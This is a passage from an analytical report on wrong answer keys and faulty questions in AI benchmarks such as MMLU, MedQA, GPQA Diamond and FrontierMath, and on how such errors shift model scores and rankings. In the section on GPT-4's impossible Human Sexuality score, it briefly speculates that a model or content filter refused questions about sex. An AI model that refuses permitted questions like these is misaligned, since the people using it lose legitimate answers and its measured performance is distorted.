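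The annotators found 338 faulty items, or 5.9% of those they checked. The estimate for the whole test set is higher, 6.49%, because it gives larger subjects more weight. Professional Law, by far the largest subject with 1,534 questions, had 18 faulty items in its sample of 100. It accounts for about 30% of the estimated faulty items in MMLU. The estimate of its faulty share has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the overall estimate is not precise to two decimal places.

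The number of faults varied widely by subject. Nine subjects had none in their samples and ten had one, while more than half of the virology sample was faulty. The table shows the seven worst subjects.

| Subject | Faulty items per 100 | Wrong key | No correct option | Several correct options | Unclear question or options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Logical Fallacies | 26 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
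| College Chemistry | 25 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Professional Law | 18 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Human Sexuality | 17 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Business Ethics | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Formal Logic | 13 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

### How copying introduced faults

Many of these questions were sound in the original textbook, quiz or exam but lost necessary text when someone copied them into MMLU. The sentence about spoiled Timothy originally belonged to a group of questions under a shared instruction to choose the fallacy that best describes the reasoning, but MMLU contains only the questions. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", and a biology question refers to question 15 for details of a squirrel population, but neither includes the text it refers to. Several Business Ethics questions ask which statements in a list are correct but include only the last statement.

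Options also went missing. Some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the source, and part of the question became option A while the original option D disappeared. Others had five options, and MMLU's four-option format left out the correct one.

Most of the virology questions come from the student resources of the textbook *Human Virology*. Many of the wrong keys belong to simple questions, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the software that collected the questions misread the answers. For example, one question asks for the name of a virus that emerges suddenly and spreads globally. The correct answer is "pandemic", but the key gives a different one. In Formal Logic, by contrast, the wrong answers were already on the publisher's website.

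A copying error can also make an item easier. One biology question asks what stabilises the coils in a protein, but its text includes the keyed answer, "hydrogen bonding between the peptide backbone atoms", so a model can get it right without knowing any biology.

### Questions that depend on place and time

The estimate of 6.49% depends on how strict the annotators were. All the questions in Professional Accounting assume US accounting practice, but few mention it. The annotators accepted 94 of the 100 questions in the sample, so they evidently did not treat this omission as a fault in itself. Stricter annotators could reject nearly all the questions in the subject for it.

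The same problem arises in Professional Law, where the questions assume US law but don't always name a jurisdiction. A question can reasonably be considered ambiguous if the missing fact would change the answer and a test-taker can't infer it. A question about a rule that is the same in most legal systems doesn't need to name a jurisdiction. If the rule differs between countries, a mention of the US Constitution is enough to show which law applies. Without any such clue, a lawyer trained in England may correctly choose a different option from one trained in Ohio.

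A sound item can become faulty as facts change. One MMLU question asks how many states are likely to have nuclear weapons "right now", and another asks when the current Dalai Lama was born. Later discoveries have left an astronomy question with no correct option. A question about informal carers avoids the problem by adding "as of 2020". The Ebola question asks for the "current best option", and one of its distractors is to develop effective vaccines. Regulators first approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, so an expert might now defend vaccination. Restoring the original quiz's answer may therefore not be enough to repair the item.

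Experts can also disagree because they use different definitions or sources. Some answers in Abstract Algebra depend on whether a ring, a kind of number system, must contain an element that acts like the number 1. Most modern textbooks require one, but some of the keys assume it isn't required. For a Global Facts question about how corrupt Ethiopians considered their political parties in 2013, two reputable sources give conflicting figures.

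Rounding produces milder cases. The keyed answer to one accounting question is $242,000, while the exact result is $241,843. No option is exactly correct, but anyone who does the calculation will recognise the intended one.

### Scores before and after removing faulty items

Gema and colleagues also compared models' accuracy on all items with their accuracy on the items without faults. The table shows results from the first version of the study, for the five subjects in which they had found the most faults by then. Each cell gives a model's accuracy in percent before and after removing faulty items, with its rank among the ten models in brackets.

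| Model | Business Ethics | Virology | Professional Law | College Chemistry | Logical Fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0613) | 79 → 93 (8 → 3) | 56 → 88 (2 → 7) | 71 → 74 (1 → 1) | 55 → 68 (9 → 7) | 89 → 96 (6 → 4) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 78 → 91 (9 → 5) | 56 → 88 (3 → 8) | 71 → 73 (2 → 2) | 47 → 60 (10 → 10) | 86 → 93 (8 → 9) |
| GPT-4o | 85 → 96 (2 → 1) | 56 → 91 (1 → 3) | 70 → 70 (3 → 4) | 61 → 71 (1 → 2) | 89 → 99 (5 → 1) |
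| Claude 3 Opus | 86 → 95 (1 → 2) | 54 → 88 (9 → 6) | 69 → 72 (4 → 3) | 60 → 72 (2 → 1) | 90 → 96 (1 → 3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80 → 88 (7 → 9) | 55 → 84 (7 → 10) | 67 → 70 (7 → 5) | 58 → 69 (6 → 6) | 88 → 96 (7 → 5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82 → 91 (6 → 8) | 53 → 88 (10 → 9) | 58 → 57 (9 → 9) | 60 → 71 (3 → 5) | 86 → 92 (9 → 10) |
| Llama 3 70B | 83 → 93 (3 → 4) | 55 → 91 (8 → 4) | 55 → 56 (10 → 10) | 56 → 67 (8 → 8) | 85 → 96 (10 → 6) |
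| Mixtral 8x22B | 74 → 84 (10 → 10) | 56 → 91 (6 → 5) | 59 → 66 (8 → 6) | 57 → 64 (7 → 9) | 90 → 99 (4 → 2) |
| Palmyra X v3 | 83 → 91 (4 → 6) | 56 → 93 (4 → 1) | 68 → 65 (5 → 7) | 59 → 71 (4 → 3) | 90 → 95 (2 → 7) |
| PaLM 2 | 83 → 91 (5 → 7) | 56 → 93 (5 → 2) | 68 → 65 (6 → 8) | 59 → 71 (5 → 4) | 90 → 95 (3 → 8) |

On the faulty version of the Virology test, ten capable models scored little more than 50%, but most of them answered about 90% of the sound questions correctly.

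College Chemistry has 100 test questions, 75 of them sound. GPT-4 matched the answer key on 55 of the 100, including 51 of the sound questions, so it matched on only 4 of the 25 faulty ones. Guessing would be expected to match about six, so 4 is low, which makes sense if a model often picks the right answer to a question whose key is wrong.

The changes in rank are weaker evidence because a few answers can move a model several places. Gema and colleagues point out that Palmyra X v3 rose from fourth to first in Virology. Removing the faulty items left only 43 questions in that subject, and the models' new scores correspond to between 36 and 40 right answers. GPT-4 fell from second to seventh with just two fewer right answers than the leaders. Before the removal, six models had the same rounded score of 56%. GPT-4's rise from eighth to third in Business Ethics is a better example, though it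 also depends on only a few questions.

Palmyra X v3 and PaLM 2, which come from different companies, have identical scores in all ten comparisons. This is very unlikely for unrelated models, so the data may contain a mix-up.

In Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty items as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues see this as possible evidence that the models memorised the keys during training, since a faulty item should not lead anyone to the recorded answer. That reasoning applies to items with wrong keys, but most of the faulty items in these two subjects have several correct options. A model that knows the subject and picks one of two correct options will match the key about half the time without having seen the item.

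### GPT-4's impossible fall on Human Sexuality

The revised version of the study also reports scores for Human Sexuality, where GPT-4 (0613) drops from 91% on all items to 43% on the sound ones. This combination is arithmetically impossible if both scores come from the same responses.

Suppose a model's accuracy is a and someone removes a share f of the items. The new accuracy is lowest if the model had scored on every removed item and highest if it had scored on none of them:

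(a − f) / (1 − f) ≤ new accuracy ≤ a / (1 − f)

In the Human Sexuality sample, 17 of the 100 items were faulty. With an original accuracy of a = 0.91 and a faulty share of f = 0.17, removing the faulty items can't lower accuracy below 0.74/0.83, or about 89%. A fall to 43% would require removing about 84% of the items.

The two scores may cover slightly different sets of questions, but this doesn't explain the gap. According to the study's appendix, the models' answers came from the public results of HELM, Stanford's harness. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, explain that HELM runs every test question, including all 131 for Human Sexuality. A score of 91% on 131 questions means 12 errors. Even if all 12 were among the 83 sound questions in the sample, GPT-4 would have 71 of the 83 right, or 86%. A score of 43% on those 83 means 36 right and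 47 wrong, so at least 35 questions must have been marked right in one column and wrong in the other.

Other entries in the revised table are impossible too. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Human Sexuality rises from 37% to 94%, although the formula allows at most 45%, or 59% if the first score covers all 131 questions. GPT-4 Turbo's score on College Chemistry rises from 53% to 76%, which would require 57 right answers on the 75 sound items, but the model gave only 53 right answers on all 100.

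Faulty keys therefore can't explain these changes. The two columns probably come from different runs or different ways of scoring the responses. The appendix lists only HELM's results from May 2024 as the source of the answers, which doesn't explain the difference.

Refusals are one possible cause, since a model or a content filter may block questions about sex. If GPT-4 answered the remaining items with about 90% accuracy, roughly half of its responses would have to be missing to produce a score of 43%. A harness may also have failed to read answers that the model did give. In HELM, the prompt shows five solved examples and the model is supposed to reply with just a letter, but Mai and Liang report that Claude 3 wrote full sentences until they told it to "answer with only a single letter".

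There is weak evidence of content blocking for Gemini. A directory of HELM results on Stanford NLP's server is named "gemini-content-blocking" and contains a run of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but that run is on OpenBookQA. There is no similar evidence for GPT-4.

A failure in one subject is easy to overlook in an overall score. Human Sexuality makes up less than 1% of MMLU's test questions, so a fall from 91% to 43% there would lower the overall score by less than half a percentage point. HELM publishes its raw prompts and responses, so readers could check at least HELM's scores.

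### Physicians relabel MedQA

For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), researchers at Google recruited 18 primary care physicians in the US to check all 1,273 test questions in the four-option version of MedQA. At least three physicians independently rated each question, spending a little over four minutes on it on average.

The physicians first answered the question without seeing the key. They could choose several options, and they noted whether the question referred to a missing figure or test result and whether seeing it would change their answer. Then they saw the key and could revise their choice. The researchers counted a vote that the key was wrong if a physician's final answer still excluded it, and a vote that the question was ambiguous if the final answer contained more than one option.

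To combine these votes, the researchers repeatedly drew committees of three at random from each question's raters, allowing the same physician to appear more than once in a committee. If two of three raters reject a key, for example, 8 out of 27 committees unanimously reject it. On average, unanimous committees found missing information in 3.8% of the questions, wrong keys in 2.9% and ambiguity in 0.7%. The total is about 7%, close to the MMLU estimate.

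On average, the physicians' answers overlapped with each other's by only about 50% before they saw the key and about 75% afterwards. Seeing the key may have reminded some of them of a fact they had missed, or persuaded them to accept its answer. Showing it kept the researchers from counting many of the physicians' own mistakes as errors in MedQA, but may also have caused them to miss some real errors.

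Removing the MedQA questions with missing information or wrong keys raised the accuracy of Google's Med-Gemini model only from 91.1% to 91.8%, so the model must have matched the key on roughly four-fifths of the removed questions. GPT-4, by contrast, matched it on 4 of 25 in College Chemistry. Many of the removed MedQA questions must still lead to the recorded answer. A missing figure, for example, may only confirm what the text already describes. Med-Gemini had also trained on other MedQA questions, which may have taught it what answers their writers tend to expect.

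Letting a majority of the committee reject a question raised accuracy to 92.9% but removed up to 20.9% of the questions. The share of MedQA counted as faulty therefore depends heavily on how many physicians have to agree.

### Faulty distractors and badly written questions

A badly written question can still have one correct option, although poor writing and faulty answers often occur together. For *Medmarks* (2026), a physician reviewed samples from four medical benchmarks. One question, about the suitable blade angle for a dental procedure, is unanswerable because its options are just "A", "B", "C" and "D", which presumably referred to a picture. Another, about the "screening area" for trachoma, an eye infection, has age ranges as options. The physician criticised its grammar and missing units, but "area" is probably a slip for "age", and a specialist could still pick the range of 1 to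 9 years.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems on a larger scale by having language models check up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks against 19 question-writing rules from educational research. Some rules concern actual faults, such as having more than one correct answer, while others concern style, such as putting numerical options in order or avoiding vague words like "mostly". Educators consider an item unacceptable if it breaks two or more of these rules, and in seven of the benchmarks, more than 90% of the items probably did. Ten models averaged 75% on such items and 83% on the rest, and removing the badly written items changed some models' ranks.

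The study also shows that trying to improve a benchmark can introduce new faults. The share of items with a distractor that is actually correct appears to have risen from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro, even though experts had reviewed the distractors that GPT-4 Turbo added. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but the distractor "does not change" is also correct, and a model that picks it is marked wrong.

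These percentages are probably too high. The human annotators of MMLU-Redux found more than one correct option in about 1.5% of MMLU questions, while the language models flagged 10%. When Balepur and colleagues checked their method against human judgments on all 19 rules, the best single model agreed with people 82% of the time, but a method that never reported a flaw would have agreed 74% of the time. The increase from MMLU to MMLU-Pro is more credible than either figure because the same models checked both benchmarks. However, they may make more mistakes on questions with ten options.

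GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of the common-sense test HellaSwag, has a similar trade-off. The share of items with several correct options fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. The trade-off is still worthwhile for a benchmark score, because a model can usually answer correctly despite clumsy grammar but has no reliable way to pick whichever of two correct options the author chose.

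## How key errors change accuracy and rankings

Wrong answer keys can distort comparisons of accuracy, even though every model faces the same keys, because some models choose the wrongly keyed answers more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested 12 models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, explicitly assumes that key errors affect all models equally. The assumption matters little in that study, which mainly measures whether a model's written reasoning reflects what actually led to its answer.

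### A formula for accuracy with wrong keys

Let e be the share of miskeyed items in a benchmark, p a model's accuracy on the sound items, and q the probability that it chooses the wrong key on a miskeyed item. The model earns (1 − e)p from the sound items. On the miskeyed ones, it gets a point only if it chooses the wrong key, which adds eq. Its observed accuracy A is therefore:

A = (1 − e)p + eq

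The simplest assumption about q is that the model knows the miskeyed items as well as the others and spreads its mistakes evenly. It then chooses the correct option with probability p, which earns nothing. The remaining 1 − p is divided among the k − 1 wrong options, one of which is the key:

q = (1 − p) / (k − 1)

Suppose 65 of 1,000 four-option items are miskeyed and a model has a true accuracy of 95%. It gets about 888 of the 935 correctly keyed items right and matches the wrong key on about one of the 65 miskeyed items, so it scores 88.9%. The table repeats the calculation for weaker models and for a smaller share of wrong keys. Gema and colleagues estimate that about 6.5% of MMLU items are faulty in some way, but only 1.42% have wrong keys.

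| Accuracy on sound items | Chance of choosing the wrong key | Observed accuracy, 6.5% miskeyed | Observed accuracy, 1.42% miskeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7% | 88.9% | 93.7% |
| 80% | 6.7% | 75.2% | 79.0% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 47.8% | 49.5% |
| 25% (guessing) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Strong models lose the most, and a model that guesses loses nothing. With 6.5% miskeyed, the gap between the first two models shrinks from 15 points to 13.7, but their order stays the same. Putting the expression for q into the formula shows why:

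A = e/(k − 1) + p · (1 − ek/(k − 1))

Observed accuracy is then a linear function of p, so wrong keys multiply the gap between any two models by the same factor, here 0.913. Their order could reverse only if more than three-quarters of the keys were wrong.

Wrong keys affect the study of a model's mistakes much more. They account for a share e(1 − q)/(1 − A) of the model's apparent errors. In the example with 6.5% miskeyed items, that share is about 24% for the model with 80% true accuracy and 58% for the one with 95%. Someone reading the better model's errors to find gaps in its knowledge would mostly be reading correct answers.

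### When the weaker model scores higher

The order can reverse if two models differ in how often they choose the wrong keys.

| | Accuracy on sound items | Chance of choosing the wrong key | Observed accuracy, 6.5% miskeyed | Observed accuracy, 1.42% miskeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% | 2% | 89.0% | 93.7% |
| Model Y | 94% | 40% | 90.5% | 93.2% |

With 65 miskeyed items in 1,000, model X gets about nine more correctly keyed items right than model Y, but Y matches about 25 more of the wrong keys. Y therefore scores 1.5 points higher despite being less accurate. If 1.42% of the items are miskeyed, Y gains only about five items over X from the wrong keys, and X stays ahead.

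In general, the weaker model overtakes the stronger one if:

e · (difference in q) > (1 − e) · (difference in p)

When 6.5% of items are miskeyed, a one-point lead on the sound items disappears if the trailing model's q, its score on the miskeyed items, is about 14 points higher than the leader's. When 1.42% are miskeyed, the difference in q must be about 69 points. Since q cannot differ by more than 100 points, wrong keys cannot reverse a lead on the sound items larger than e/(1 − e), where e is the share of items that are miskeyed. That limit is 7.0 points at the 6.5% error rate and 1.4 points at 1.42%. If one model leads by more than e in the published scores, wrong keys alone cannot have put it ahead.

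Adding more questions of the same quality reduces sampling error but not the error from wrong keys. On MMLU's 14,079 test questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 0.25 points. If 1.42% of the items are miskeyed and two models' values of q differ as much as X's and Y's, wrong keys shift the gap between the models' scores by 0.54 points. A benchmark four times as large would halve the standard error but leave this shift unchanged.

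### Why some models choose wrong keys more often

If Model Y were as accurate on the miskeyed items as on the correctly keyed ones, it would choose the correct option on 94% of them and the wrongly keyed option on at most 6%. Its figure of 40% is therefore possible only if something makes it err more often on the miskeyed items.

Memorisation is one such reason, because a model that saw the benchmark during training may have stored the recorded answers, including the wrong ones. Suppose model Y memorised the keys to 39% of all items and, on faulty items it did not memorise, chooses the wrong key 2% of the time. Then q is about 40%. Y's 94% on the sound items also includes memorised answers, and its accuracy on unfamiliar questions would be only about 90%. Correcting the keys would put X back in front, but Y would keep the points it gained by memorising correct keys.

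*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes the same effect in a test of whether a system can identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. A system that had memorised the public labels would keep giving the old answer after a correction, so its accuracy on the corrected items should fall. The paper also warns that when the leading systems score within a point of each other, a few percent of wrong labels can determine their order.

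A shared misconception can have a similar effect without memorisation. For example, the keyed answer to a question about why summer is warmer than winter might be that the Earth is closer to the Sun. A model that has learned this common mistake gets the mark, while one that correctly chooses the tilt of the Earth's axis does not. The wrong key raises every model's score without changing the ranking if all of them share the misconception, but it narrows the gap between weaker and stronger models if only the weaker ones do.

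Image classification provides an estimate of q. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. People have since checked the labels and found 11.1% of them wrong. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, failed to match the label on a quarter of the images, and 28% of those were mislabelled. These make up about 7% of the whole set, so the classifier must have matched the wrong label on the other 4% or so that were mislabelled. It therefore matched about 37% of the wrong labels, which puts q at about 37%. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, q would be close to zero. Wrong labels probably tend to name something that looks similar, and the classifier had learned from labels made in a similar way.

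### Ambiguous items cost less but add noise

*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives an example of a miskeyed MMLU item, which asks for a biotic factor (one involving living things) that could affect a population's growth. The key is the destruction of the ozone layer, but the correct option is a sudden reduction in the animal food resource. An ecologist can show that the key is wrong and correct it.

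An ambiguous item can't be repaired this way. If two options are equally correct and one of them is the key, a model that knows the subject gets the point about half the time. A model with 95% accuracy would lose about 19 points on 20 miskeyed items but about 10 on 20 ambiguous ones. If the model picks between the two correct options at random, its score on 20 such items has a standard deviation of about two points. A model can also gain a lasting advantage over others for an irrelevant reason, such as a habit of choosing the option listed first.

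People may disagree about whether an item is ambiguous. The same paper criticises a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge: "Kramer wrote a self-referential book. What might that book be about?" The options are a counter, a coffee table, a backpack and a bedside table. The key is the coffee table, because Kramer, a character in the television series *Seinfeld*, writes a coffee table book about coffee tables. The paper classes the item as underspecified, since any furniture is equally plausible to someone who doesn't know the episode. But a reader who has never seen the series could work it out, because "coffee table book" is a common expression and the other options do not name a type of book. The item tests language as well as trivia, and removing it would help models that are bad at both.

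### How far rankings move in practice

Concern that label errors affect rankings predates today's language-model benchmarks. As Guo notes, Northcutt and colleagues audited ten test sets in 2021 and showed that these errors can change the order of models. Guo found moderate changes on ImageNet-Hard, a newer set of images selected because a model could not classify them. For 32% of the images that came from ImageNet, none of the accepted answers was correct. Correcting the labels moved models in the top ten by up to two places, but it changed the best model's accuracy by only one point. So even with this many wrong labels, the points that model gained and lost were either few or nearly equal in number.

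Balepur and colleagues ranked ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed the items that broke two or more of their question-writing rules and ranked the models again. Removing items can change a ranking by chance, so they also removed the same number of items at random and averaged the results over 100 draws. The table shows the six best models, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | All items | Badly written items removed | Random items removed |
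|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1) | 95.8% (2) | 91.6% (1) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.4% (2) | 93.7% (4) | 90.8% (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3) | 96.1% (1) | 90.9% (2) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4) | 95.3% (3) | 89.9% (4) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 83.2% (5) | 91.9% (6) | 87.2% (5) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.5% (6) | 92.7% (5) | 86.8% (6) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first place, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. The four weaker models kept their ranks because the gaps between them were larger. *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, was 0.927 between the full and cleaned sets and 0.986 between the full and randomly reduced sets. A statistical test showed that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

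GPT-5's accuracy rose almost four points when items were removed at random, which should barely change it. The researchers probably drew as many items from each benchmark as survived the cleaning, which gave less weight to benchmarks with few well-written items. If so, the fairest comparison is between the last two columns. By that comparison, the cleaning itself raised accuracy by 5.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.2 for GPT-5 and 2.9 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

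The result is only indirect evidence about wrong keys, because a clearly written item with a wrong key may break none of the writing rules. Balepur and colleagues also removed the items they had found online, and the ranking did not change. That is mildly reassuring about memorisation, though their web search missed some items that people could find.

### The argument for an accuracy ceiling

Some researchers think that faulty items do little harm until models become very good. One of GPQA's authors set out this argument in a 2024 post on a New York University website, *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, after people on Twitter had found an error in a GPQA question. It has five steps:

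1. If an expert who did not write a question arrives at the writer's answer, the question probably has a single correct answer.
2. Experts matched the writer's answer on 65% of all the questions collected for GPQA. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert acknowledged or described a mistake of their own, which raises the agreement to 74%.
3. Up to 26% of the questions may therefore be faulty.
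4. Models learn to answer sound questions before they learn to match the keys of faulty ones.
5. Up to 74%, a higher score therefore means more of the knowledge that the benchmark is meant to test. Above 74%, it may mean something else.

The post concludes that faulty questions make the upper end of a benchmark's range unusable, but that results below it are still useful. It treats the rate of expert agreement as a ceiling, above which differences between models may no longer be worth measuring.

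The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. In the formula, this step keeps q close to zero until p is close to one, so the highest score a model can reach without matching faulty keys is 1 − e. Such a low q is plausible when nothing points towards the wrong key, but memorised keys and common misconceptions can raise q at any level of ability.

Even if q is zero, faulty items distort scores well below the ceiling. With 26% faulty items, a model that can answer half of the sound questions scores 37%. The argument works better for measuring progress over time, since the score still rises with ability, and for comparing models that are far apart. But faulty items can change the order of two models with similar scores anywhere on the scale. On the GPQA Diamond leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, DeepSeek V3 has 54.55% and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o has 53.79%.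 Both are far below any plausible ceiling, but the gap is only one and a half questions, so two faulty items could decide which model ranks higher.

The post notes an exception for predictable faults, since a model can learn to answer such questions as the writer intended. The question that started the discussion was about Kraus operators, which describe how noise changes a quantum state. It wrongly described them as a property of the state, and one of the coefficients was also wrong. One expert checker admitted to a careless mistake but agreed with the writer's answer, and noted that a solver could have found it by ruling out the other options. A physicist who contacted the author after GPQA's release could also tell which option was meant. The post argues that models scoring well above the ceiling are getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. It describes this as a useful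 skill in its own right, but it is not the scientific knowledge that people usually take the score to measure.

### GPQA Diamond at 96%

The 74% applies to all the questions the GPQA team collected, before it selected the 198 Diamond questions. For a question to be selected, both expert checkers had to be right, or one had to be right and the other had to have made a clear mistake. The post puts the true share of sound Diamond questions somewhere between 74% and 100%. It would be 100% if the checkers' agreement with the writer always meant a question was sound, but a checker can reach the writer's answer for the wrong reason. The author guesses that this is rare but has no measurement of it.

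Newer models provide a test. On Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3%, which leaves about seven questions on which it does not match the key. Every faulty item on which a model fails to match the key is among its apparent errors, so e(1 − q) cannot be larger than 1 − A. This limits how many faulty items the benchmark can contain:

e ≤ (1 − A) / (1 − q)

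| If the model matches this share of faulty keys | Largest possible share of faulty items | Number of questions out of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7% | 7 |
| 25% | 4.9% | 10 |
| 50% | 7.4% | 15 |
| 75% | 14.8% | 29 |
| 86% | 26% | 52 |

If GPQA Diamond were as faulty as even the lower end of the post's range, GPT-6 Astra would have to match about 86% of the faulty keys. That is hard to believe if the keys are simply wrong, unless the model has memorised them. It is easier to believe for questions like the one on Kraus operators, where the wording is wrong but the intended answer is still recognisable. The high scores therefore rule out a large number of wrong keys that models have not memorised, but the benchmark could still contain many small faults.

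The pattern of models' answers suggests a similar number. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it analysed, or 3.6%, because stronger models tended to agree on an option other than the key. No subject experts checked these six, and the paper counts them as correct, noting that GPQA's distractors are meant to look plausible. The similarity between 3.6% and 3.7% may be a coincidence, and some of the six are probably hard rather than wrongly keyed.

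MedQA, a set of medical questions, shows more directly that models can score above the ceiling implied by the share of faulty questions. The physicians who checked MedQA for Google found faults in about 7% of its questions, which suggests a ceiling of about 93%. In *From Small to Large*, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna both scored 94.7% on the same 1,273 questions. Even if they answered every sound question correctly, they must have matched the key on more than a quarter of the faulty ones. A ceiling calculated this way is therefore too low when many of the faults are mild, as they seem to be in MedQA.

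Key errors affect rankings more than scores. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argues in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that GPQA was only really saturated in the winter of 2025, two years after its creation. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models. On its final leaderboard, from September 2026, the top ten models score between 93.2% and 95.5%, a range of four to five questions. If seven questions are faulty, the models' answers to those seven could determine the whole order. The choice of evaluator matters almost as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 94.4% and ranks fourth on this leaderboard, while at its high setting it scores 95.3% and ranks third on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard.

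### Hard benchmarks tend to collect wrong keys

When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from questions that models still get wrong. This selects for questions with wrong keys as well as difficult questions, because wrong keys are usually more common among a model's apparent errors than in the whole benchmark.

In Guo's main experiment, 66 classifiers all failed on 1,892 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Of these images, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the full set. Only about one in nine was a correctly labelled image of a single object for which no classifier named anything in the picture, which is the kind of image that builders of hard benchmarks want. Careful selection by people may prevent the problem. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, but human annotators then chose the clear ones. Guo estimates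 that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, and tested eight language models on both versions. Accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the full test and 30 to 40 points on the items with faulty questions or answers. If the whole gain comes from those items, they make up about a quarter of the test.

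### FrontierMath before and after its correction

Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, has no answer options to choose from. Its answers are typically large integers or complicated formulas, so a model that solves a problem correctly has almost no chance of matching a wrong key by accident. With q close to zero, the formula becomes A = (1 − e)p, so wrong keys lower every score by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged.

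The share of faulty problems turned out to be much larger than expected. Epoch AI originally estimated it at 7%, and its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) used 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

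The low estimate of the error rate had probably led to a wrong conclusion about difficulty. In October 2025, Epoch AI counted the problems in the three lower tiers that any model had solved in any run, and got 165 out of 290, or 57%. It guessed that repeated attempts would not bring this above 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. The later correction changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, so only 57% had been free of known errors. The two percentages match partly by luck, since models may have solved some problems despite an error. Still, many of the problems that looked too difficult probably had a wrong answer in the key.

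Correcting the errors raised all models' scores and left the ranking similar, according to Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog that cites Epoch AI. The formula predicts this for open answers. Models may still gain by different amounts, because a model benefits from a corrected problem only if it can solve it.

An earlier correction raised some models' scores more than others. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page reported faults in two of the roughly 50 problems in the hardest tier. In one, the grading program had rejected correct solutions, and regrading gave a point to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. The other problem was misstated. Epoch AI corrected it and reran all models that had scored above 10%, but only GPT-5.2 Pro and one other version of GPT-5.2 solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore gained about four percentage points from the two corrections,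 while most other models gained nothing.

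## Finding faulty questions from the pattern of model answers

An expert who spent five minutes on each of MMLU's 14,079 test questions would need more than 1,100 hours to check them all. Evaluators can use the model results they already have to decide which questions to check first. On a sound question, stronger models should pick the keyed answer more often than weaker ones. If the key to the barometer question is mistakenly humidity, a model that guesses at random still picks it a quarter of the time, while a model that knows what barometers measure never does. Stronger models then score worse than weaker ones on that question, which makes it suspect.

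The direction of this trend is more informative than the overall score, because most models also miss hard questions whose keys are correct. On those questions, however, the models that answer correctly tend to be the strongest.

### Item response theory

*Item response theory* puts this idea into a formula. Researchers first used it to measure people's abilities with exams. As *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains, it treats each response as the result of the test-taker's ability and of the item's difficulty and discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A version with four numbers per item gives the probability P that a model picks the key:

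P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

- θ is the model's ability, on a scale where the tested models average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.
- b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which P is halfway between c and d.
- a is the item's discrimination. The larger it is, the more abruptly P changes around b.
- c is the value of P for very weak models, usually close to the chance level.
- d is the ceiling, the value of P for very strong models.
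- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5.

The table applies the formula to three invented four-option items, all with a = 2 and c = 0.25. The ordinary item has b = 0 and d = 1, so a model with θ = 1 picks the key with probability 0.25 + 0.75 · σ(2), or 91.1%. The other two items each differ from the ordinary one in a single parameter: the hard item has a difficulty of b = 2, and the miskeyed item has a ceiling of d = 0.

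| Item | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.9% | 62.5% | 91.1% | 98.7% |
| Hard | 25.2% | 26.3% | 33.9% | 62.5% |
| Miskeyed | 22.0% | 12.5% | 3.0% | 0.4% |

Suppose four models with these abilities answer a new item, and only the weakest picks the key. This pattern has a probability of 18.6% under the miskeyed curve, 4.6% under the hard curve and 0.02% under the ordinary curve. A wrong key is the best of the three explanations, but four models are too few to rule out a lucky guess on a hard item.

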